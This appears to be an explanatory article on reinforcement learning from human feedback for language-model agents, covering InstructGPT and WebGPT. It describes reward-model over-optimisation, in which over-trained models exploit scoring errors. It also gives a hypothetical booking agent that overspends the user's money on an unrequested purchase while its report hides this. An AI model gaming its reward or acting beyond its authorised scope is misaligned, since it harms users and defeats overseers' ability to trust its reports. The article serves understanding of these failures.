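# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in language-model agents: what it improves and what it leaves unaddressed

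## What human feedback training is, and what an agent needs from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer defines a reward, such as the score in a video game, and the system learns by trial and error to get more of it. Much of what people want from a computer has no such score. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people can read two and say which is better. RLHF turns these choices into a reward and trains the system to increase it.

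The method started with agents and only later moved to text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and chose the better behaviour. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the technique to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to written instructions in general, which produced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. In the move to text, the technique became a method for judging single pieces of text. Developers now use models trained this way to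 build agents, which are language models that call tools, read the results and choose what to do next.

### The three steps

Human feedback training starts with a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a large body of text. Such a model does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the online RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since one question often follows another.

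Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write examples of good responses, and the model trains to predict them token by token. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but developers exclude the prompts from it so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users will ask. Each example follows a fixed format that labels every message as system instructions, user or assistant, and the model learns to write the assistant's messages.

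In the second step, developers fit a reward model. Evaluators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers take a copy of the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy so that preferred responses get higher numbers. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

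Here r(A) is the score of response A. The predicted probability that evaluators prefer A is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A scores 1 point higher, about 88% when it scores 2 points higher, and about 95% when it scores 3 points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the evaluators' choices.

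Only the differences between the reward model's scores affect its predictions, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. The preference signal therefore records that A beat B, but not whether either was any good. The choices are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs of summaries, and that their hired evaluators agreed with the researchers on about 77%. Even a very good reward model will therefore often mispredict what one particular person would have picked.

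Reinforcement learning is the third step. The SFT model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No person reads these responses; the reward model stands in for the evaluators. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

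The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, usually the SFT model. The constant β sets how heavily that change is penalized. For a single response, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response a thousand times more likely, the penalty is about 0.69, which is subtracted from the response's reward.

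The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the evaluators' judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason that a model trained only to maximise the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced this failure by training a series of summarisers with progressively weaker penalties. They asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the posts' own authors. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. One over-trained model's summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and the model used nearly the same phrases for different posts. The penalty helps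 prevent the model from repeating one high-scoring pattern and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The penalty does not make the reward model more accurate, though. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where a second "gold" reward model replaced human judges, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. This finding may be sensitive to the training settings, according to the paper, but it is consistent with the formula, which penalizes distance from the starting model whether or not the reward model is accurate.

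In theory, the exact solution to this objective is to multiply the starting model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1. On this account, preference training reweights responses the starting model could already produce. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this solution to derive a method, DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. It makes the largest adjustments where the model ranks the pair in the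 wrong order.

### From one reply to a loop of actions

In the set-up of Ouyang and colleagues, each episode ends after the model answers one prompt and receives a reward. An agent instead runs in a loop. Wolfe's practitioner overview, *Agentic RL*, lists its parts as a language model, instructions, tools and an environment the tools act on. When the model's text contains a tool call, a surrounding program pauses the model, carries out the call, appends the result to the text and lets the model continue. After each round, the program checks a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps or a statement from the model that the work is complete.

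Suppose a user writes, "Book me a train to Thursday's meeting if it costs under 80 pounds." The agent checks a calendar and finds that the meeting is at 11:00 in Leeds. It searches a timetable and finds a non-refundable 64-pound ticket on a train that arrives at 10:20, and a flexible ticket for 92 pounds. It calls the booking tool for the cheaper ticket and sends the user a confirmation. The run's trajectory is the full record of its messages, tool calls, results and final answer. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, formally defines a trajectory as a series of turns, each with reasoning, an action and an observation, followed by a final answer and a reward of 0 or 1.

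The training objective for agents looks almost the same as the one for single replies. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as expected reward minus β times a KL term, with the whole trajectory in place of the reply. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases and shows how they differ. In preference training there is one state, the prompt, and the episode always ends after one response. An agent acts many times in an environment it can only partly observe, and the same action can lead to different results.

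The agent also reads text it did not write, such as the calendar entry and the timetable. Developers mask this text from the loss, as they mask the user's prompt in fine-tuning, so that the model isn't trained to generate it. These results may still be wrong or out of date, and the agent bases its next decision on them. A bad summary does nothing until someone relies on it, but a non-refundable ticket spends the user's money as soon as the agent buys it. In training, as Wolfe explains, developers give every run its own isolated copy of the environment so that mistakes in one run cannot affect another. A deployed agent acts on the user's real bank account instead of a copy.

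A long agent run typically gets a single reward at the end, which makes it hard to tell which of the many steps contributed to it. This is the credit-assignment problem. It is mild for chat replies. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of the problem, gives their length as around 500 tokens in early RLHF work. Agent runs range from ten turns to more than a hundred, and in one reported software-repair setup the average run took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

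Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm widely used for agents, runs the same task several times. For each run, it subtracts the group's average reward from the run's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then applies the resulting value to every token the model wrote in that run, so good and bad steps get the same credit. Suppose the agent tries the train booking eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a value of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A run that read the calendar correctly and found the right trains but then booked Friday gets −0.58 even for the correct steps. A successful run that included three pointless searches gets +1.73 for those searches too. If all eight runs fail, every value is zero and the agent learns nothing.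 Averaging over many attempts partly corrects this, because correct calendar lookups turn up more often in successful runs, but longer runs make the signal noisier.

Researchers have proposed many remedies; Zhang counts 56 core methods up to July 2026. The method in *TRACE* gives credit at each tool call. After every tool result, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct answer, and the step earns credit if that probability rose. This training raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 7.2 to 35.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult search questions. Because the comparison is with the model before training, the gain reflects the whole training process, not step-level credit alone. The method also needs a known correct answer to measure progress against. Search questions have one, but a train booking has several acceptable outcomes, including booking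 nothing.

The original human feedback method partly avoided the problem. Christiano and colleagues treated a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards at each step, so they could learn a reward for every step from people's comparisons of clips a second or two long. Their contractors typically answered a query in three to five seconds, which is too little time to compare two 64-turn software repairs.

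### Four things the train booking requires

To handle the train request well, an agent must do four things, and it can fail at any one of them while succeeding at the others.

The agent has to interpret the request. "Thursday's meeting" is an entry in a particular calendar. "A train to" the meeting means one that arrives before it starts, though the user never said so. Whether 80 pounds has to cover the journey home as well is unclear, and a sensible agent might ask. Preference training addresses this need most directly, since evaluators can judge whether a reply fits what the user meant. However, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators had not written the prompts and might misjudge the user's meaning.

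The agent must also break the request into steps: find the time and place, work out the latest arrival time, search, compare prices, buy, and confirm. The order matters because the agent has to compare prices before it buys. Evaluators can judge a plan if the reply contains one.

To carry out the steps, the agent also has to pass the right station and date to the booking tool, read the response correctly, and handle a payment page timeout without buying a second ticket. Comparing two written replies gives no information about whether it can do these things, because the agent hasn't acted yet.

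Finally, the agent has to stay within its authorised scope, the set of actions that the user has permitted, explicitly or by clear implication. This user has permitted one purchase, on one condition. If the only seat left costs 92 pounds, the agent should buy nothing and tell the user why. An agent might instead buy a discount card for 35 pounds, which lowers the fare to 61 pounds, and then book the ticket. It has understood the request, planned cleverly and carried out the plan without error, and the ticket does cost under 80 pounds. But it has spent 96 pounds of the user's money, including 35 on something the user never mentioned. An evaluator who saw only the message "Booked, 61 pounds, arrives 10:20" would have no reason to mark it down.

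The term "instruction-following layer" refers to an agent's learned tendency to treat text as a request and try to fulfil it. The RLHF Book explains that instruction tuning adjusts the existing network, using the same loss function as the original text prediction but different data. The tendency is therefore not a separate module that an engineer could remove and inspect, and it may change when later training adjusts the same weights for another purpose.

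### Rewards that do not come from people

Much of that later training uses task rewards, which a program assigns by checking the result, for instance by running unit tests or comparing the final answer with the known one. Wolfe describes ToRL, in which a model with access to a code interpreter solved mathematics problems for a reward of +1 when the answer was correct and −1 when it was not. An extra penalty for code that failed to run brought no improvement, perhaps because it made the model too cautious about writing code. Unlike comparisons of replies, task rewards train the agent in carrying out a task, and polished prose doesn't affect them. However, they measure only what the program checks. A program that looks for a valid Thursday ticket under 80 pounds would pass the agent with the discount card. It would also fail the agent that rightly booked nothing, unless someone had included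 that case in the check.

In AI feedback, a model compares the responses instead of a person. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which people write a rubric, a language model applies it to pairs of responses, and the resulting choices train a model in the same way as human choices would. This is cheaper, and a model can read a trajectory of 100,000 tokens that no human evaluator would finish. However, people contribute only the rubric, and the judging model's blind spots affect the reward. For the train booking, a rubric might include the line "buys nothing that the user did not ask for". Whether the judge would catch the discount card depends on whether it sees the tool calls or just the closing message.

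Developers train current systems on a mix of human preferences, AI feedback and task rewards, often in successive stages, and seldom publish the proportions. When a deployed agent does something it wasn't authorised to do, observers cannot tell from its behaviour alone which of these signals led to the action, or whether any did.

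## InstructGPT: teaching a text predictor to follow instructions

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarize and answer questions, but users had to present each task as a text for it to continue. Someone who wanted a translation would write a few sentences with their translations, then add one more sentence and leave its translation blank, a method called few-shot prompting. Plain requests often failed. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story assignments.

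InstructGPT was OpenAI's 2022 attempt to make a text predictor follow instructions. Its training is easier to interpret than the mixed training of current systems because people provided all the demonstrations and comparisons, and the researchers tested the model after each stage.

### The experiment

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. Some prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. The contractors wrote the rest, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions and the project needed such prompts at the start.

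For SFT, the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst, so each prompt gave the reward model 6 to 36 pairs to learn from. Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, with no human labels. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), all using the same 6-billion-parameter reward model.

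Evaluators then compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time. Part of that gap arose because GPT-3 handles bare requests poorly, so two of the researchers each spent an hour searching for an opening text that would get it to follow instructions. Evaluators still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the best text they found. They also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, a model over 100 times its size. On closed-domain tasks such as summaries, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, evaluators found made-up content in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

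### What demonstrations did and what comparisons added

Much of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning. Evaluators preferred GPT-3 with the opening text to plain GPT-3, the SFT model to both, and the models trained with reinforcement learning to all three. The content of the demonstrations seems to have mattered more than their number. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. The FLAN version won only 29.8% of its comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 version won 26.8%.

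Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time, a clear gain, but the design doesn't isolate its cause. The reinforcement learning run used about 12 times as much computation as SFT and a much larger set of human judgements, and the researchers did not test what the same effort would have achieved if put into more demonstrations. The win rates also don't consistently measure how far apart the models are. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model about as often as they preferred it to GPT-3 with the opening text, although they ranked the SFT model above GPT-3 with that text.

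The two stages also affected accuracy in different ways. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's public announcement of the project, gives the rate of invented content as 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT. (The paper's figure of 21% pools models of different sizes.) So SFT removed most of the invented content, and reinforcement learning brought some of it back. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score changed little after SFT, from 0.224 to 0.206, then rose to 0.413 for InstructGPT.

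Nobody tested why the rate of invented content rose again, but the paper's details suggest two possible reasons. First, the contractors' demonstrations were short (half of those for their own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer), and a short answer leaves little room for invention. Second, the contractors who made the training comparisons were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness. Evaluators still preferred InstructGPT overall to a model that invented content less than half as often.

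One sample shows why this matters for agents. InstructGPT was asked to make a shopping list from a stuffed zucchini recipe that states no amount of beef, and it listed eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef. A reader can correct the invented amount of beef, but an agent with access to a grocery site might order it.

### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax" and worry that developers will avoid any technique with a high one. The table gives their scores for the 175B model at each stage of training, with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 tests answering questions about a paragraph, DROP tests counting or arithmetic over a passage, and HellaSwag tests picking the most sensible continuation of a text.

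| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

To reduce these losses, the researchers mixed ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training data into reinforcement learning, using eight times as many of these examples as reinforcement learning episodes (last column). This recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and evaluators liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without the added data. The released InstructGPT results come from this version.

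The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty, up to 100 times the default on the 1.3B model, but it never fully restored the lost performance. This is likely because the penalty measures how much the model has changed on customers' prompts, not on translation or reading comprehension.

Scores on DROP barely recovered, partly because of how the test was set up. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3. The SFT model could evidently still do the task and had only become worse at identifying it from a prompt without examples. The model trained with reinforcement learning but no pretraining mix scored 27.8 even with examples, so the lack of examples doesn't fully explain its loss.

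InstructGPT is now obsolete, but developers still face the trade-off. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the RLHF Book, Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, who found in 2023 that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. He also says the developers of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, chose a final version with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over versions that did best on chat tests.

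Reinforcement learning does not always reduce performance on other tasks. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to mathematics problems, without human ratings, and found scores on six non-mathematical benchmarks essentially unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. In the InstructGPT experiment, reinforcement learning reduced performance more than SFT did. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that the reward and the training data matter more than the algorithm.

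### What the evaluators rated

The contractors sorted the customers' prompts by purpose. Generation, such as writing a story or an advert, made up 45.6%, open questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. Most of the rest were requests to rewrite, summarize or classify a text, or to extract information from one. Half of the prompts used for reinforcement learning had 62 tokens or fewer. Even for chat, the evaluator read the conversation so far and rated only the next reply.

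On the rating form, evaluators gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and recorded whether it followed the instruction, met the stated constraints, made things up or gave harmful advice. The form had no box for choosing the wrong tool, recovering from an error or acting without permission, because the model had no tools and took no actions. One of the paper's illustrative prompts reads "Look up 'cowboy' on Google and give me the results." Since InstructGPT couldn't search, an evaluator could only judge the text it wrote in reply.

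About a quarter of the prompts for the reward model contained explicit constraints, so evaluators had many chances to reward responses that paid attention to them. This feedback should help an agent notice a price limit in a request, but it gives the agent no practice in keeping to that limit while making a booking.

### Simple mistakes and harmful obedience

InstructGPT handled some easy prompts badly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said nobody could predict this accurately and listed the relevant factors. It also did worse on prompts that set several conditions at once, such as a request for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Ordinary agent tasks often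 combine conditions in this way, as the train booking does with its destination, arrival time and price.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused the hedging. They had asked contractors to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general. They attribute the sock answer to having few training prompts with a false premise. If they are right, more of these prompts would help with errors like the sock answer, but more comparisons under the same instructions would reinforce the hedging.

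The InstructGPT researchers consider the model's greatest limitation to be that it usually does what the user asks even when this could cause harm. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave practical tips, where GPT-3 had only added more questions. When instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. In both cases the training had worked as designed, because the contractors put helpfulness first when they compared outputs for training. The researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

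### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general. The contractors were mainly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The researchers wrote the rating instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so their views shaped the ratings too.

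Customers influenced the result through the prompts they sent. For most of the project, OpenAI picked them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. Customers' interests may also conflict with those of the people who use their products. In the paper's example, a customer wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible.

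Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In most cases only one person judged each comparison, which saved money but left no record of where others would have disagreed. To check that the model had not just fitted these contractors' quirks, the researchers recruited new evaluators who had produced no training data. The new evaluators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also tested reward models on contractors outside their training group and predicted those contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for contractors inside it. These checks are good evidence that the model did not just fit individual quirks, but they are weak evidence about other people's preferences because all the evaluators came from the same vendors. The researchers think it is impossible to align a system to everyone's preferences at once.

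### Does the training create ability or make it usable?

In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining and could teach little by comparison. Theory also suggests this, because the exact solution to the RLHF objective only reweights responses the starting model could already give. The small budget limits how much the model could have learned, but it doesn't show that the model learned nothing. This matters for agents because more feedback might teach them to carry out harder tasks if it can add new skills, but if it only makes existing skills easier to reach, those skills must come from elsewhere.

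The frog story supports OpenAI's view. InstructGPT wrote it in French, and it also answered questions about code, although over 96% of its training data was in English and code was rare. It learned from this data to treat a French sentence as a request, since so few examples could hardly have taught it French. GPT-3 could also do such tasks with careful prompting, and it answered one question about a piece of code correctly about half the time. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. When they gave the frog prompt in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English.

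The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more systematic test, which compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%, but some individual scores changed much more. GRE Quantitative rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, and SAT Math fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Multiple-choice exams also leave out much of what RLHF is supposed to improve. OpenAI did not compare written answers, because the RLHF version's ability to follow instructions would have given it an advantage.

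In the same year, *LIMA* named the unlocking view the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. The paper's model, also called LIMA, was a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. According to an expert's answer in *OpenScholar* (2024), a project on summarizing scientific literature, human judges rated LIMA's replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That is impressive for so few examples, but the judges preferred GPT-4's replies in the other 57% of cases.

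*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) showed that the hypothesis fits some skills better than others. Improvements in style and format levelled off after about 100 training examples, but performance on mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising as a power of the number of examples. Fine-tuned models also learned to use facts newer than their pretraining data. The RLHF Book similarly advises that small, focused datasets can be enough for chat, but not for mathematics or code.

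*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure the superficial part of alignment directly by changing only the last layer of a base model. This reproduced the safety gains of full training but left a gap on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on TruthfulQA.

These disputes partly turn on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a quantity:

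complexity of a task at score s, given a model = length of the shortest program that reaches s using that model

The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changed weights. If a short program is enough, the model already had most of what the task requires. On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the base model Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. No base model in the study had scored above 29.6% unaided. By this measure, changing only the last layer was an inefficient way to reach the model's knowledge, so the remaining gap did not show that the model lacked it.

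Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested models before and after post-training, which covers everything that follows pretraining. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the base model Olmo3-7B reached at most 68.5%, and only with about 3 megabytes of added information. After post-training, adding more than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. For a smaller model, SmolLM3, the best score they could reach rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. This may not reflect new ability, because the post-training data included training material for this test and there may be an undiscovered way to get a higher score from the base model. Post-training also includes more than human feedback, so the study cannot show what human ratings contributed.

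Another 2026 paper, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argues that SFT with good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for change may only amplify existing behaviour. This contradicts the common assumption that SFT only brings out old behaviour and reinforcement learning discovers new behaviour. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* gives an example of such amplification. When reinforcement learning on mathematics followed SFT, the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but lost some of its rare successes. The share of problems it solved in one attempt rose, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell.

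Most of the evidence suggests that human preference training makes existing ability usable. The clearest signs of new ability come from training on mathematics and reasoning, where the examples demonstrate much of the skill. Lambert disputes the conclusion that preference training is therefore trivial. He compares two versions of Tülu 3, an open model, and finds that the preference-tuned one gives similar information in longer, more structured answers, which he considers a real benefit to readers. Headings and bullet points don't help an agent use a booking tool, but greater reliability helps it a great deal. If each step of a 20-step task succeeds 90% of the time and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time, even if the agent has learned nothing it couldn't sometimes do before.

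## WebGPT: human ratings train an agent that browses the web

InstructGPT could only write, so its evaluators had only text to judge. In December 2021, shortly before InstructGPT appeared, OpenAI researchers applied much the same training to a model that took actions before it answered. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to research questions on the web and support its answers with references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One typical question is why society decided that certain words are "bad".

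### A browser made of text

At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, its past actions and the text at its current place on the page. It had to reply with one of these commands: search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, jump to the top, go back, quote a passage, or stop. Any other text had no effect but used up a turn. The program carried out the command and prompted the model with a new summary, which was its only memory of earlier steps.

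When the model quoted a passage, the program saved the extract as a reference, along with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ended when the model issued a stop command, reached the maximum number of actions (100 in the evaluations) or reached the limit on quoted text. One version of the stop command let the model skip a question as nonsensical or controversial. Otherwise, if the model had at least one reference, the program gave it the question and its quotes, and it wrote the answer without access to anything else it had read.

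The researchers removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model couldn't copy existing answers. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

### Imitation, reinforcement learning and selection

GPT-3 could not use this browser without training because it didn't know the commands. Contractors therefore recorded 6,209 demonstrations in a graphical version of the browser, spending about 15 minutes on each, and the model learned to predict their commands. This is SFT applied to actions as well as text, and it made the browser useful even without training on comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 58.7% correctly by itself and 69.5% when it could draw on the answers of the largest model trained this way.

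The contractors also compared 21,548 pairs of answers. About 16,000 of these trained the final reward model, and the researchers kept the rest for evaluation. They then used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n selection, also called rejection sampling. Reinforcement learning started from the imitation model and used a KL penalty, as in InstructGPT. In best-of-n selection, the imitation model attempted the same question n times, and the program kept the answer with the highest score. Selection doesn't change the model's weights, but each answer requires n browsing sessions.

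The table gives the results for the 175B model, with ties counted as half a win.

| Model | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation model | 58% |
| Best-of-64 selection | Imitation model | 68% |
| Best-of-64 selection | Demonstrators' answers | 56% |
| Best-of-64 selection | Top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection beat reinforcement learning. Selection used far more computation because it made 64 attempts instead of one. Those attempts also let the system visit many more sites and evaluate the results afterwards, which helps because the web is unpredictable and a page's usefulness is unclear until it is opened. The reward model had trained mostly on answers from imitation and selection, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Finally, reinforcement learning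 needs much more tuning than selection, which has almost no settings to adjust. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

The distance each method moved the model gives some support to the third explanation. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 article on optimising imperfect measures, discusses the KL divergence that selection produces:

KL for best-of-n = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

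For n = 64, this KL divergence is about 3.2. The 175B reinforcement learning model reached about 12 by the end of training, so it moved much further from the imitation model but improved less than selection did. However, selection cannot replace reinforcement learning when developers want a large change. OpenAI estimates that reaching a KL divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 attempts per question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also found that true quality follows different curves under selection and reinforcement learning.

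Combining reinforcement learning with selection hardly improved on selection alone. Nakano and colleagues note that reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour less varied, which would leave fewer distinct attempts to select from. They also found that tuning the imitation model carefully closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

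Selection suits web research because discarding 63 of 64 attempts wastes little except computation. An agent that tried the train booking 64 times on the live site could buy 64 tickets before anyone picked the best run. It would need a copy of the site to practise on, or a rule that it only proposes a purchase and waits for approval.

### How good the answers were

The 56% win rate over the demonstrators is the stronger evidence that comparisons helped, because a model that only imitates people would not be expected to beat them more than half the time. Nakano and colleagues concede that such a model might still do so if it were less erratic than the people it imitates.

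For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed WebGPT's references and hired new contractors, who received only brief instructions. They trust this result less because evaluators struggle to check facts without references, and many Reddit questions attract only a few careless answers. People also go to that forum for original explanations, which the researchers had not trained WebGPT to provide.

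On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, 75% of the best WebGPT model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. This beat GPT-3 but fell short of human performance. The figures differ so much because an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions under one of the two prompts tested, while WebGPT almost always attempted an answer. WebGPT sometimes relied on a bad source. For example, when asked whether someone who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

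OpenAI says in its announcement that the model was about as accurate as its demonstrators on ELI5 questions, and attributes its shortfall on TruthfulQA partly to unreliable sources. The contractors had rated the trustworthiness of sources throughout, but almost always for ELI5 questions. The model evidently didn't fully apply what it learned from these ratings to questions designed to mislead.

### What the evaluators saw

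Each comparison took about ten minutes. The evaluator read the question, the first answer and its quoted references, then rated how trustworthy the references were. The evaluator then marked how well the references supported each claim and whether the claim was relevant. After doing the same for the second answer, the evaluator compared the two on several points and gave a final rating of overall usefulness. For most of the project, only the final rating was required in nine out of ten comparisons.

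The instructions ranked unsupported claims as the most important factor, ahead of whether the answer addressed the main question. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Evaluators did not have to check whether claims were true, because the researchers thought this would be too difficult and subjective. Checking a claim against a quote is easier, and so is writing clear rules for doing it. Even so, contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

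The researchers trained the reward model only on the final rating, treating "much better" as "better". They also tried training it to predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

The reward model received only the question, the quotes and the answer. Evaluators did not rate the browsing itself, including the search terms, the links the model followed, and the pages it opened but did not quote. Nakano and colleagues list the ability to inspect the whole browsing process as an advantage of WebGPT over GPT-3, but nothing found in such an inspection affected the reward.

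### What the ratings taught about choosing steps

Suppose WebGPT researches a question twice, and both runs end with the same two quotes and the same answer. In the first run it opens eight pages, five of which contradict the answer. In the second it opens two pages, and both agree with the answer. The reward model gives both runs the same score because its input is identical. Reinforcement learning on that score cannot teach the agent to report the disagreement in the first run or to look further in the second. Later researchers have formally analysed the effects of such training when evaluators see only part of an agent's work.

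Ratings can still influence the steps indirectly, because searches that tend to lead to well-rated answers become more common. In WebGPT's reinforcement learning, however, the model got little practice at browsing. After each full episode, the researchers inserted 15 more in which the model only wrote a new answer from the quotes it already had, because this roughly doubled what it learned from a given amount of data.

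In the best-of-64 system, the agent learned when to search, click and quote by copying people. A reward model trained on the comparisons then picked one of the finished answers, so the comparisons did not affect how the agent chose individual steps. WebGPT is therefore good evidence that human ratings can improve an agent's results, but weaker evidence that they can teach it which steps to take.

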